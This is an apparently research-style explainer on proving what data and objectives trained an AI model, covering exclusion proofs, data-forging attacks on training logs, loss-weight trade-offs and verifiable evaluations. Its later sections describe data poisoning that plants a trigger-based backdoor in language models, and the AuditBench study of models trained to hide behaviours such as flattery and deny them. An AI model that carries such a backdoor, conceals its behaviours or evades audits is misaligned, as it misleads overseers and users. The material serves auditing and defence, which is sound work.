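Suppose an outsider brings a document with hash 47 and asks the developer to prove it is *not* in the dataset. The developer shows that 41 is in position 4 and 58 is in position 5. It supplies 23 and $N_{12}$ for the left half of the tree and 66 and $N_{78}$ for the right half, so the verifier can compute the root. The verifier can tell the positions from the side on which each neighbouring hash joins. Because the list is sorted, 47 would have to come between 41 and 58, and there is no position between 4 and 5. For a hash below 07 or above 94, the developer only has to show the first or last entry.

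The exclusion proof is reliable only if the list is sorted. If the developer had put 47 rather than 94 in position 8, 41 and 58 would still be neighbours and the proof would still pass, even though 47 is in the list. So the developer must also prove, once, that every hash in the list is larger than the one before.

Training needs the documents in random order, so the developer needs two commitments, one to the sorted list and one to the list in training order, and a proof that both lists contain the same documents. The equation for lookup tables in the section on zero-knowledge proofs can prove this if each entry counts exactly once.

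### Answering without revealing the neighbours

In this example, the outsider who asked about 47 also learned four hashes from the dataset. Anyone with a guess about the dataset's contents could hash the guess and compare it with those four. Mixing a secret random number into each hash would prevent this, but then the outsider couldn't work out where its own document belonged.

A *zero-knowledge set* avoids the problem. The developer commits to a set once and can then prove whether any given item is in it, while revealing nothing else. The construction gives every possible item its own place in a very large tree. The developer builds only the branches that lead to items in the set and puts a special commitment at the top of each empty branch. When someone asks about a place in an empty branch, the developer can extend the branch down to it, but only to show that the place is empty.

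In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) combined such a set with a zero-knowledge proof of training. In the thesis's example, a bank suspects a credit-scoring firm of training on stolen customer records but cannot show those records to an auditor without a further breach of privacy. The bank commits to its records, and the firm commits to its training data and proves each training step. The auditor then learns which of the firm's training samples are in the bank's set, without seeing any records.

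Sharma tested this on linear and logistic regression, using credit-card data with up to 23 features per customer. The audits identified every record that came from the bank and produced no false matches. At the largest setting, proving a training step took about 3 seconds and produced a proof of about 80 kilobytes. Each lookup in the set added 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes. At that rate, the lookups alone would add about 19 hours and 300 gigabytes for a corpus of 15 million documents.

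Sharma acknowledges that nothing yet forces the training proof and the lookups to use the same data. The training proof uses commitments to columns, such as all the customers' credit limits, while the lookups use commitments to rows, one for each customer. The firm could therefore train on the stolen records and give the auditor clean rows to look up. This is a serious gap, and Sharma makes closing it the top priority for future work.

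### Proving that half of the data were safety examples

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term *distributional property attestation* for a developer's proof to a verifier that the proportion of training records with some attribute, such as the share that describe women, meets a value both sides know. If every record is labeled for that attribute, the program only has to add up the labels and compare the total with the number of records.

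Both sides need to agree on what they are counting. Suppose half the documents in a dataset are safety examples, which average 100 tokens, and the rest average 900. The safety examples then supply only a tenth of the tokens. If the loss averages over tokens, they have a tenth of the influence, though a reader might expect half. A developer can also draw some documents many times and others never. The most informative claim is therefore about the tokens that entered training steps rather than the documents in the dataset.

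Many properties of training data are not already labelled. For example, a verifier might want to know that fewer than 1 per cent of the documents in a corpus contain instructions for making weapons. The two sides can agree on a classifier, a separate model that flags such documents, and the developer can run it inside the proof. For each document, the program checks the Merkle path, runs the classifier, and adds 1 to a hidden counter if the classifier flags the document. It then checks that the final count is below 1 per cent of the total. The verifier sees neither the documents nor the exact count.

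This requires proving one run of the classifier for every document, so the developer would probably use a random sample instead. The sample can be small if the corpus is well within the limit. If 1 per cent or more of the documents would be flagged, a random sample of 688 has less than a one in a thousand chance of containing no flagged documents. The verifier has to choose the sample after the developer commits to the corpus.

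The certificate is only as reliable as the classifier. If 1.5 per cent of a corpus is harmful and the classifier catches 60 per cent of the harmful documents with no false alarms, it flags 0.9 per cent of the corpus. The developer can then truthfully certify "under 1 per cent flagged", although the harmful share is 1.5 per cent. A developer could also run the classifier first and delete everything it flags. The certificate would then show zero per cent flagged, but about 0.6 per cent of the remaining corpus would still be harmful documents that the classifier cannot recognise.

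### Proving that nothing else was used

Exclusion proofs and property proofs both describe the committed dataset, so they establish little about the model if the developer also trained it on other data. The completeness claim, that the developer used no other data, is therefore the most important, and it is also the hardest to prove.

For a full proof, the initial weights must come from a public rule and a random seed. Every step must start from the exact weights and optimiser state the previous step produced, and every example in every batch must have a path to the committed dataset. The last step must produce the weights customers use. Checking only a sample of the steps can miss a few undeclared documents.

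Information can also reach the weights without passing through a document. A reward model carries its labellers' judgements, and a loss that trains the assistant to imitate another model carries what that model learned. Training code can contain data too. A completeness claim therefore has to list every input to the run, and the same questions apply to the training of each model on the list.

Choosing among finished runs lets in a little more information. If a developer trains forty models and keeps the one that scores best on a secret test, the final model carries some information about that test. But picking one of forty conveys at most about 5.3 bits, less than it takes to store a single letter of plain text. This can inflate the test score, but it is far too little to convey the contents of a textbook.

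### The argument that a log cannot show absence

Suppose that a developer made no commitment before training but kept a proof-of-learning log. A patient later asks whether her record was in the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that the log cannot prove that it wasn't. They were studying *machine unlearning*, in which a developer removes the influence of someone's data from a model, for instance by retraining without it. Their argument runs as follows:

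1. The verifier accepts a log if each saved copy of the weights follows from the previous copy and the listed batch, within some tolerance.
2. A batch changes the weights only through its average gradient, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Two examples with gradients 1 and 5 average 3, and so do two examples with gradients 2 and 4.
3. The developer has the whole log. It can leave all the saved weights alone and replace only the batches that contained the patient's record.
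4. The tolerance cannot be zero, because honest recomputation gives slightly different numbers on different hardware.

If the developer can find close enough substitutes, they can produce two acceptable logs for the same model, one with the record and one without. This is called *forging*. It is much easier than the thief's task in proof-of-learning, since the thief has only the final weights and must invent the entire training history.

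Thudi and colleagues also proved that substitutes become easier to find as batches grow. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of $\sigma^2$ around their mean $\mu$, then for the average $\bar g$ over a batch of $b$ examples,

$$\Pr\big(\|\bar g - \mu\| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $b = 1{,}000$, a batch has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling more than 0.1 from the mean. Two separately drawn batches therefore both fall within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 81 per cent of the time.

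They tested the idea on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a training step that used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were a distance of about $10^{-6}$ from the logged ones. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance was still below $10^{-4}$.

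Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) showed in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* that a developer could use a forged log to deny having trained on an example, even when the accusation was correct. Such accusations come from *membership inference* attacks, in which someone studies a model's behaviour to work out whether it trained on a particular example. They called the forged log a *proof of repudiation* and counted it as valid if it led to nearly the same model and the attack gave the same results on both. By this standard they could repudiate at least 98.8 per cent of the training images of digits and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects.

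Forging failed for outliers because no other examples had similar gradients. This offers some reassurance to a patient with a very unusual record, but less to an author whose article resembles many others on the same subject.

### How close the forgeries really come

The weak point in these experiments is the tolerance. Thudi and colleagues deliberately left open how large it should be, and a forgery passes only if its error looks like ordinary rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured both kinds of error on four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights:

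| Number format | Largest honest error | Error when forging a whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | About $10^{-6}$ | At least 10,000 times larger |
| 16-bit (float16) | About $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | At least 10,000 times larger |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | About $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | About 100 times larger |

A verifier that knows the honest error can easily reject these forgeries. Replacing a single example is easier, because the rest of the batch stays the same. With batches of 100 and the bfloat16 format, which is common in large training runs, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest error and otherwise about ten times as large. But an example usually appears once in every pass through the data, and the developer has to forge every appearance. Forging is hardest early in training, when the model has not yet learned the example and the example's gradient is large.

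The verifier's hardware also matters. For LeNet-5, honestly repeating a step on the same GPU gave an error of about $10^{-8}$, so a forgery with the $10^{-6}$ error that Thudi and colleagues achieved would be detectable. When Suliman and colleagues switched to a different type of GPU with deterministic settings on, the honest error rose to $10^{-6}$. A verifier that had to tolerate that much error might accept the forgery.

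With exact arithmetic, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero. Suliman and colleagues got identical results by using deterministic settings on the same hardware, and the rounding method of Srivastava and colleagues gives identical results across three types of GPU. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) require an exact match. They give conditions that a verifier can check at a particular point in training. If the conditions hold, no other set of examples leads to the same weights. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled. According to Suliman and colleagues, however, this analysis covers only the existing kinds of attack, which look for substitutes among the developer's other training examples.

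A developer could also try to invent examples. Suliman and colleagues prove that this is impossible for batches of one in a fully connected network, because two different labelled examples never have the same gradient. It can be possible for larger batches. They constructed altered batches of digit images with almost exactly the right gradient, but the pixel values fell outside the range that an image file allows, so a verifier would notice. They conjecture that finding valid images is computationally infeasible.

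*The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that in linear regression, the examples that exactly match a given gradient form a set of *measure zero*, so an example picked at random would almost never be one of them. But a forger can search for a match deliberately. In a model with one weight $w = 1$ and the gradient $(wx - y)x$, for instance, the examples $x = 2, y = 1$ and $x = 1, y = -1$ both have a gradient of 2. Given the first, a line of algebra is enough to find the second.

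### What commitment in advance leaves open

Having the developer commit to its dataset and batch order before training protects against forgery better than requiring exact arithmetic. Substitute data would have to match the gradient at the model's weights at a given step, and the developer doesn't know those weights until it trains the model. If it has already published its commitments, it cannot swap the data or change the batch order afterwards.

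A developer can hide its use of a forbidden record by training twice. It first trains in secret with the record and finds a substitute for each batch that contained it. It then commits to a dataset without the record, arranges the batches to include the substitutes, and trains again. The result would be close to the secret model, and because every step of the second run is genuine, even a zero-knowledge proof of the entire run would be valid. Thudi and colleagues anticipated this, writing that verifiable computation alone would not stop forging and that verifiers would also need some control over where data came from.

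*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to existing proofs of unlearning by retraining. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines forging as a formal game and proposes defences against two known attacks. In one, the developer controls the random sampling of batches, and in the other, it swaps in similar examples of the same class. The jointly chosen seed described earlier should help too, because it stops the developer from deciding which examples go into a batch together, though the developer still decides what the dataset contains.

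### When the same content has a different hash

A hash detects identity, not meaning. If the developer moves one comma in the document with hash 47, the new hash might be 83. The altered document goes between 80 and 94, and the developer can still prove that nothing in the dataset has hash 47. The same proof would pass in all of these cases:

| What the developer trained on | What the verifier would need instead |
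|---|---|
| The document with a comma moved | Hashes of short runs of words, or of text with the punctuation removed |
| A paraphrase | A model, run inside the proof, that measures similarity of meaning |
| A translation | A similarity model that works across languages |
| Synthetic text from another model that had trained on the document | An exclusion proof for that other model's training data |
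| Other data, but starting from a base model that had trained on the document | A certified history of the base model, back to its random weights |

Hashes of short word sequences, such as those in Liu and Sharma's record, detect copied passages even when the rest of the document has changed. A careful paraphrase may share no long sequence with the original, and a translation almost certainly shares none, so these hashes can miss test questions that a model saw in paraphrased or translated form.

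A similarity model could search for rewritten versions of a document, but like other classifiers, it makes mistakes. It will flag two newspapers' independent reports of the same football match if its threshold is loose, and miss a free translation if the threshold is strict. The two sides would also have to agree on the model and the threshold before training, and the developer could then rewrite documents until they passed.

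Synthetic text makes it even harder to certify which data shaped a model. Suppose that one model trains on a medical textbook and writes ten thousand questions and answers, and a developer then trains its assistant on those. The developer can prove that the textbook is not in its dataset. No single question may resemble any passage in the book, even though together they teach most of what it contains. A publisher and a safety regulator may well disagree about whether this counts as using the textbook, because they have different reasons for asking, so the claim should state in advance whether such indirect use counts.

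For most assistants, the largest gap in certification is the base model's training data. The developer trained the base model on far more text than the later stages use, often before anyone asked for commitments to the data. An exclusion proof for the fine-tuning data is still useful to a company that wants to know its documents weren't used at that stage, but it doesn't show whether the base model was trained on them.

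### Why a small share can still matter

Claims that certain data made up only a tiny fraction of a training set are reassuring only if a tiny fraction has a tiny effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this holds for documents meant to create a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on up to 260 billion tokens. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per weight, and the others received half or twice that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

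The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

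Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody knows whether more complicated behaviours follow the same rule or whether the rule holds for models much larger than 13 billion weights. In a related experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Still, the gibberish result removes the main reason for ignoring very small amounts of data.

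A certificate that less than 1 per cent of the tokens are harmful would allow up to 2.6 billion harmful tokens in the largest of these runs, while the planted documents contained only 420,000. Sampling doesn't help much either. If all the documents were about the same length, a random sample of 35,000 would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of including at least one of the 250 planted documents. The verifier would need to sample about 1.9 million documents for a 95 per cent chance of including one, and the classifier would then have to detect it.

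Even if the developer in the running example proved that exactly half of its data came from the safety set, the assistant could still have a backdoor. To rule one out, the developer would have to prove something about every document, for instance that a classifier flagged none of them, and prove that it trained on no other documents. Even then, the proof would only cover the kinds of planted text the classifier could detect.

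The developer may also be a victim. Souly and colleagues consider an attacker who puts documents on the public web and waits for someone to collect them. An honest developer would then unknowingly commit to the planted documents along with everything else, and its completeness proof would still be valid. Once someone discovered the attack, an investigator with the planted documents could ask every developer with a committed dataset to prove whether that dataset contains exact copies, and use the results to decide which models to examine first.

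## Whether a certified objective certifies a trade-off

Suppose the developer has proved that it trained its assistant on the helpfulness loss plus 0.5 times the safety loss, using committed data and nothing else. A hospital that reads the certificate will probably reason like this:

1. The safety loss had a weight of 0.5.
2. Training minimised the weighted sum.
3. The finished assistant therefore gives up half a unit of helpfulness for each unit of safety it gains.

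The certificate establishes the loss weight but not that training reached a minimum. Even at a minimum, the conclusion about the trade-off holds only under conditions that the certificate may not cover.

### What a loss weight means at the minimum

A model with a single weight θ is enough to show what is right about this reasoning. Let the helpfulness loss be $(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and the safety loss be $\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0. Let $w$ be the *effective weight*, the number by which the safety loss really counts relative to the helpfulness loss. Training then minimises

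$$(\theta-1)^2 + w\,\theta^2$$

The slope of this sum is $2(\theta-1) + 2w\theta$, which is zero at

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

With $w = 0.5$, the minimum is at θ = 0.667, where the helpfulness loss is 0.111 and the safety loss is 0.444. Lowering θ by another 0.001 would reduce the safety loss by 0.00133 and raise the helpfulness loss by 0.00067, which is half as much. At the minimum, the exchange rate between the two losses is exactly $w$. So the hospital is right in this case, if it means the helpfulness given up for the next small gain in safety.

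The average helpfulness lost per unit of safety gained so far is lower. A developer that ignored safety would end at θ = 1, with a helpfulness loss of 0 and a safety loss of 1. Compared with that model, the one trained with $w = 0.5$ has a safety loss 0.556 lower and a helpfulness loss 0.111 higher, an average of 0.2 units of helpfulness lost per unit of safety gained. The average is lower because the early safety gains reduced helpfulness very little and the later ones reduced it more.

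### One certified weight, several models

The effective weight depends on more than λ. When the developer averages the weighted losses over the whole batch, it is again $w = \lambda p/(1-p)$, with $p$ the share of safety examples. In every row of this table λ is 0.5, and a proof that covered only λ would be valid:

| What the developer did | Effective weight | θ | Helpfulness loss | Safety loss |
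|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took half of each batch from the safety set | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Took a tenth of each batch from the safety set | 0.056 | 0.947 | 0.003 | 0.898 |
| Took half, but divided the safety loss by ten in the code | 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.002 | 0.907 |

Cutting the safety data to a tenth and dividing the loss in the code each leave about 90 per cent of the safety loss.

Even the effective weight doesn't determine how much helpfulness the model loses, which also depends on how far the two goals conflict. Suppose the safety examples were milder, so that the safety loss was $(\theta-0.9)^2$. With $w = 0.5$, training would end at θ = 0.967. The exchange rate would still be 0.5, but the helpfulness loss would be 0.001, a hundredth of what it was before. The certificate would look the same in both cases unless it covered the data.

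A useful certificate must therefore cover, in one statement, the weight on every loss term, the code for each loss with its scale and mask, the averaging rule, and the content and share of each dataset. If any of these is missing, an outsider cannot work out what effect λ = 0.5 had.

### Training that stops before the minimum

Suppose the developer first trains on helpfulness alone and reaches θ = 1. It then adds the safety loss, with an effective weight of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01. Each step closes 3 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.667. After 10 steps, θ is 0.912, and the exchange rate between the losses at that point, $(1-\theta)/\theta$, is 0.096. After 100 steps, θ is 0.683 and the rate is 0.465. Every step follows the declared objective exactly, so proofs of the 10-step and 100-step runs are equally valid.

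Developers of large models usually stop training when the computing budget runs out or further training brings too little improvement, so this gap is normal, and a developer could prove how large it is. At a minimum of the combined loss, the gradient of the helpfulness loss and the weighted gradient of the safety loss cancel each other. The developer could compute both gradients at the final weights, on a random sample of examples, and prove their values with about as much work as proving one training step. In the 10-step model they are −0.175 and 0.912, which are far from cancelling. In a large network, gradients that did cancel would show that the two goals were in balance at that point, but not that training had found the best balance available.

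The optimiser can also weaken the effect of λ during an unfinished run. Adam divides the gradient for each model weight by a running average of that gradient's size. For example, if a model weight affects only the safety loss and has a steady gradient of 0.4, its gradient in the objective is 0.2 when λ = 0.5 and 0.02 when λ = 0.05. Adam divides the first by about 0.2 and the second by about 0.02, so the model weight moves about the same distance either way. λ still matters for model weights that affect both losses, because it sets the relative size of the two losses' gradients.

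### Balances that no loss weight selects

The toy model has another convenient property, which is that every sensible balance between the two goals corresponds to some value of $w$. Researchers call a model *Pareto optimal* if no other available model does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and they call the set of results such models achieve the *Pareto front*. Suppose that only three models are available:

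| Model | Helpfulness loss | Safety loss | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.9 | Total at λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three are Pareto optimal, and many people would choose B as the compromise. But B never has the lowest total, because it beats A only when λ is above 1.5 and beats C only when λ is below 0.667. Training with λ = 0.5 selects A, the option with no concession to safety, and raising λ from 0.9 to 1.1 is enough to switch the choice from A to C.

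*CRAFT* (2026), which tunes prompts to balance quality against length, traces this limit to a 1997 result by Das and Dennis that no weighted sum can recover the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the geometry. The weights set the slope of a straight line, which slides towards the front until it touches. The line touches the parts that bulge towards it and passes over any dent, so it misses B, which is in a dent.

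It is less clear how much this matters for language models. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports irregular results from using weighted sums to explore the trade-offs in a language-model alignment task, and attributes them to the non-convexity of networks with billions of parameters. But *AutoScale* (2025) points to many large experiments in which weighted sums performed as well as more complex methods or better. According to that paper, the difficulty is finding good weights for the sum, which can take many training runs. A developer that searched for λ in this way chose the value for the results it gave in one set-up, so the value has little meaning outside that set-up.

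*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which λ determines the result. If the losses become strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature) after a suitable change of variables, each λ has exactly one best solution, and every Pareto-optimal balance is the solution for some λ. The paper shows that these conditions can hold for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the usual set-up for chat assistants. The argument applies when the model can assign any probabilities to its possible actions. A real network cannot do this because it has a limited number of parameters, so the result is an idealisation for an assistant.

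Even under these conditions, equal changes in a loss weight do not produce equal changes in the model. Jiang and colleagues compare the weight to a dial that moves the solution along the front at an uneven speed, and their method spaces the weights so that the solutions are evenly spaced. In the toy model, raising $w$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the safety loss by 0.556, while raising it from 5 to 5.5 lowers it by 0.004. A certified minimum weight of 0.5 could therefore be a strong commitment for one developer and almost no commitment for another.

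### What normalisation does to reward weights

Reinforcement learning adds a step that can change the effect of λ or remove it. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method, the program samples several answers to each prompt and adds up the rewards for each answer. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

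Suppose the program samples two answers per prompt, and each reward is either 1 or 0. If both answers are equally helpful but only one is safe, their totals differ by λ. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also proportional to λ, cancels λ, so the safe answer gets an advantage of 0.707 whether λ is 0.5 or 0.05. If one answer is helpful but unsafe and the other is safe but unhelpful, the helpful one gets the 0.707 advantage for any λ below 1. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference model, every λ between 0 and 1 therefore gives exactly the same training. With larger groups and finer scores, λ regains some influence.

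In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related loss of information. With two answers and two equally weighted rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so an answer that meets both goals is reinforced no more than an answer that meets one. They propose normalising each reward separately, multiplying the results by the reward weights, and then adding them. With the same rewards, this made one small model up to 6.3 per cent more accurate on competition mathematics problems than GRPO did, while keeping more of its answers short.

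The effect of a declared λ depends on whether the program adds the rewards before or after normalising them. Suppose λ gives safety a weight of 0.5, and scores within a group have a standard deviation of 2 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. If the program adds the rewards first, a typical difference in safety contributes 0.05 and a typical difference in helpfulness contributes 2, a ratio of 0.025. If it normalises each reward first, the ratio is 0.5, 20 times as large. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one with the largest scale supplies about 91 per cent of the quantity that GRPO uses for scaling. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding two rewards before normalising let one dominate the gradient by roughly a factor of ten. A claim about reward weights therefore has to include the normalisation rule.

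Some objectives are also easier to satisfy than others. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn, the model often concentrates on it, and even a large difference in the reward weights may not fix this. Giving the model the easier reward only if its score on the harder one reached a threshold worked better. After this change, the model's behaviour reflected adjustments to the reward weights more faithfully.

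A condition such as "no helpfulness reward for an answer with a safety score below 0.8" may be more useful to an outsider than a loss weight such as "λ = 0.5", because it is easier to interpret and checking it inside a proof takes only one comparison per answer. The condition still describes how the developer trained the model and does not guarantee how the model behaves.

### From losses to behaviour

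The exchange rates so far are between losses, but the hospital cares about refusals and useful answers. A safety loss can be a poor proxy for safety, just as a reward model can.

The balance can also shift between the training examples and new ones. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) trained networks that edit other models to meet requirements such as reduced bias. One of its methods guarantees an exact Pareto-optimal balance on the training data, but the paper notes that the guarantee doesn't extend to the validation and test data. An assistant receives requests that differ from its training examples far more than test data usually do.

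The most direct answer to all these difficulties is to stop inferring the outcome from the recipe and measure it.

### Commit first, take the test afterwards

A developer can prove how a hidden model scores on a test without proving anything about how it trained the model. The system from Liang and colleagues works in this order:

1. The auditor chooses a loss and a range of acceptable scores. The developer turns the model's architecture and this loss into a fixed set of constraints.
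2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and commits to the score and to the output of every layer. It then proves, from the last layer back to the first, that each output follows from the one before it and the committed weights.
5. The auditor accepts if every check passes and the score is in the range.

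For a safety test, the auditor could write harmful requests, each followed by a suitable refusal, and measure the model's loss on the refusals. To look for unfair treatment, the auditor could compare the model's losses on two groups of texts. Only the last part of the proof changes from one test to another, and that part took at most 1.5 per cent of the measured proving time.

Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on a text of 512 tokens and a single A100 GPU. Checking the proof takes under half a second. They timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers in arrays of the right size, estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, and added up the results, without running complete proofs of real models. The developer must also commit to the weights once,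 which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the reported rate, would take roughly half an hour for the 13-billion-weight model.

Proving takes little compute because each proof covers one forward pass and none of the training. At 131 seconds each, 200 texts would take a little over seven hours on one GPU, however long the training run was.

A developer could obtain the same certificate after training with λ = 0, or after copying the model from a competitor, if the model scored well enough. Liang and colleagues caution against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance. Like other fixed-point proofs, it covers only the rounded copy of the model.

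The safety test is limited because the loss on a written refusal measures only how probable the model finds those particular words. A model could give them a low probability and still refuse in different words. To find out what the model would write, the auditor has to request proved answers and grade them. If the developer reveals the answers, the auditor can grade them itself, and the grading needs no proof.

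Having the developer commit first protects the test only if the auditor keeps the texts secret until then, and the public might never know about a leak. As one safeguard, the auditor can commit to a large bank of test texts beforehand, then use public random numbers to select from it after the developer has committed. The auditor also needs new texts for the next model, since the developer will have seen the old ones.

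### Proving many answers, and that customers get the same model

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general system, which converts models from a standard file format into constraints. The system proved outputs from eight kinds of model with hidden weights. Each proof took about 3 seconds for a small image classifier and 2,781 seconds for a language model with only 250,000 weights. A language model needs a proof for every token it generates, though the developer can produce these proofs in parallel.

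The developer can publish every test answer with its proof, which lets anyone calculate other scores later, but a competitor could use the answers to train an imitation. Alternatively, the developer can combine the proofs into one that reveals only the final score. This protects the developer better but gives the outsider less information, and a single score can hide poor results in particular categories. A face-recognition system can have high accuracy overall and do much worse for some groups of people, and an assistant can have a good average refusal rate and still fail on one kind of request. The developer and the outsider should therefore agree before the test on separate scores for the categories that matter.

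South and colleagues also address the case where a provider tests one model and serves another. The provider answers customers at normal speed, and a customer can later pick an answer and demand a proof that the tested weights produced it. If customers challenge answers at random, the chance of exposing a swap follows the same formula as for sampled training steps.

Newer work makes such checks much faster by accepting weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in a Merkle tree, and the verifier opens a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. Proving takes milliseconds, while full proofs for models with billions of weights take minutes. In experiments on an image classifier and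 Llama-2-7B, the protocol detected the forgeries it was tested against.

The method assumes that models that behave differently have clearly different intermediate values. It may be less reliable against a provider that serves a slightly altered version of the tested model, such as one trained for another day. The verifier also sees the values it opens, so a developer with secret weights would need to know how much those values reveal. For a test with thousands of questions, Anchuri and colleagues' method may still be a better choice than a full proof of a few dozen, since repeated checks raise the chance of detecting cheating.

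### Joining the training proof to the test

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) proved both the training and the test with a system called ZkAudit. In the first stage, the developer commits to its dataset, takes the order of the examples from a public source of randomness, and proves every training step from a random or public starting model. In the second, an auditor can send any function of the data and the weights. The developer computes the function, reveals only the result, and proves that it used the data and weights from the first stage.

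In the running example, one function could count the safety examples and another could compute the two losses on the auditor's texts. The outsider would then have a recipe claim, a data claim and an outcome claim that all refer to the same model.

ZkAudit works for small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, and the most precise setting kept accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that checking a training set of about 1,000 flower photographs for similarity to a copyright holder's work would cost $108. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film would cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the accuracy required. The system reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against data tampering.

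### Why a rate needs a second model

Two proved scores give one point on the trade-off. In the toy model, the developer would prove a helpfulness loss of 0.111 and a safety loss of 0.444. The hospital would know how well the model does on both goals, which may be all it needs to decide whether to buy. But it would not know how much helpfulness the developer gave up for safety, because that requires comparing the model with one the developer didn't release.

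Proving only the scores that improved can be misleading. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on specialist text lowered the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 and on computer science text from 1.63 to 1.34. The same kind of training raised the loss on the original text from 1.19 to 1.63. A certificate for the specialist scores alone would omit this increase.

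To put a price on safety, the developer needs a *reference model* and proved scores on both goals for both models:

| Reference model | Its helpfulness loss | Its safety loss | Apparent price of one unit of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with $w = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Trained with $w = 0.45$ | 0.096 | 0.476 | 0.47 |
| Deliberately poor | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |

The reference trained with $w = 0$ gives the average trade-off over all the safety gained, and the reference trained with $w = 0.45$ gives roughly the trade-off for the last small gain. Both are valid, but they measure different things. The deliberately poor reference makes the released model seem to have sacrificed very little for safety.

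The verifier should therefore name the reference before training and ask for proof that the developer trained it in the same way, with only the weight on the safety loss changed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe an audit of this form, in which the developer trains twice, changing the inputs or a setting the second time, proves both runs and compares the results. For their film recommender, they put the total cost at $8,456, about twice the cost of proving the training once. Two runs can also differ by chance if their random seeds differ, so the developer should use the same seed or train several references.

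For a large model, a second full training run would be too expensive. A checkpoint from just before safety training requires no extra run, and Liang and colleagues allow for a committed reference model of this kind. The comparison then measures the effect of everything the model learned after that checkpoint. If the same stage also taught the assistant to write better code, the gain in helpfulness could hide the loss caused by safety training.

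### What a passed test leaves out

South and colleagues write that a certificate of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a model passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from one kind of request, an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of such requests. An assistant that answers ten million of them a day could still fail up to 30,000 times a day. The bound also doesn't apply to other kinds of request. Random tests will almost certainly not include the trigger phrase for a backdoor like those that Souly and colleagues planted.

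An auditor can look for problems more cleverly than by random testing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. One of the ten guesses was correct in 35.5 per cent of investigations when the agent used ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent when it also had the most effective extra tool.

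The agent knew there was something to find, which an auditor of a real product would not know. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and had a limited budget for each investigation. Although a stronger investigator would probably do better, the results give little reason to treat a clean report as proof that a model has no hidden behaviours.

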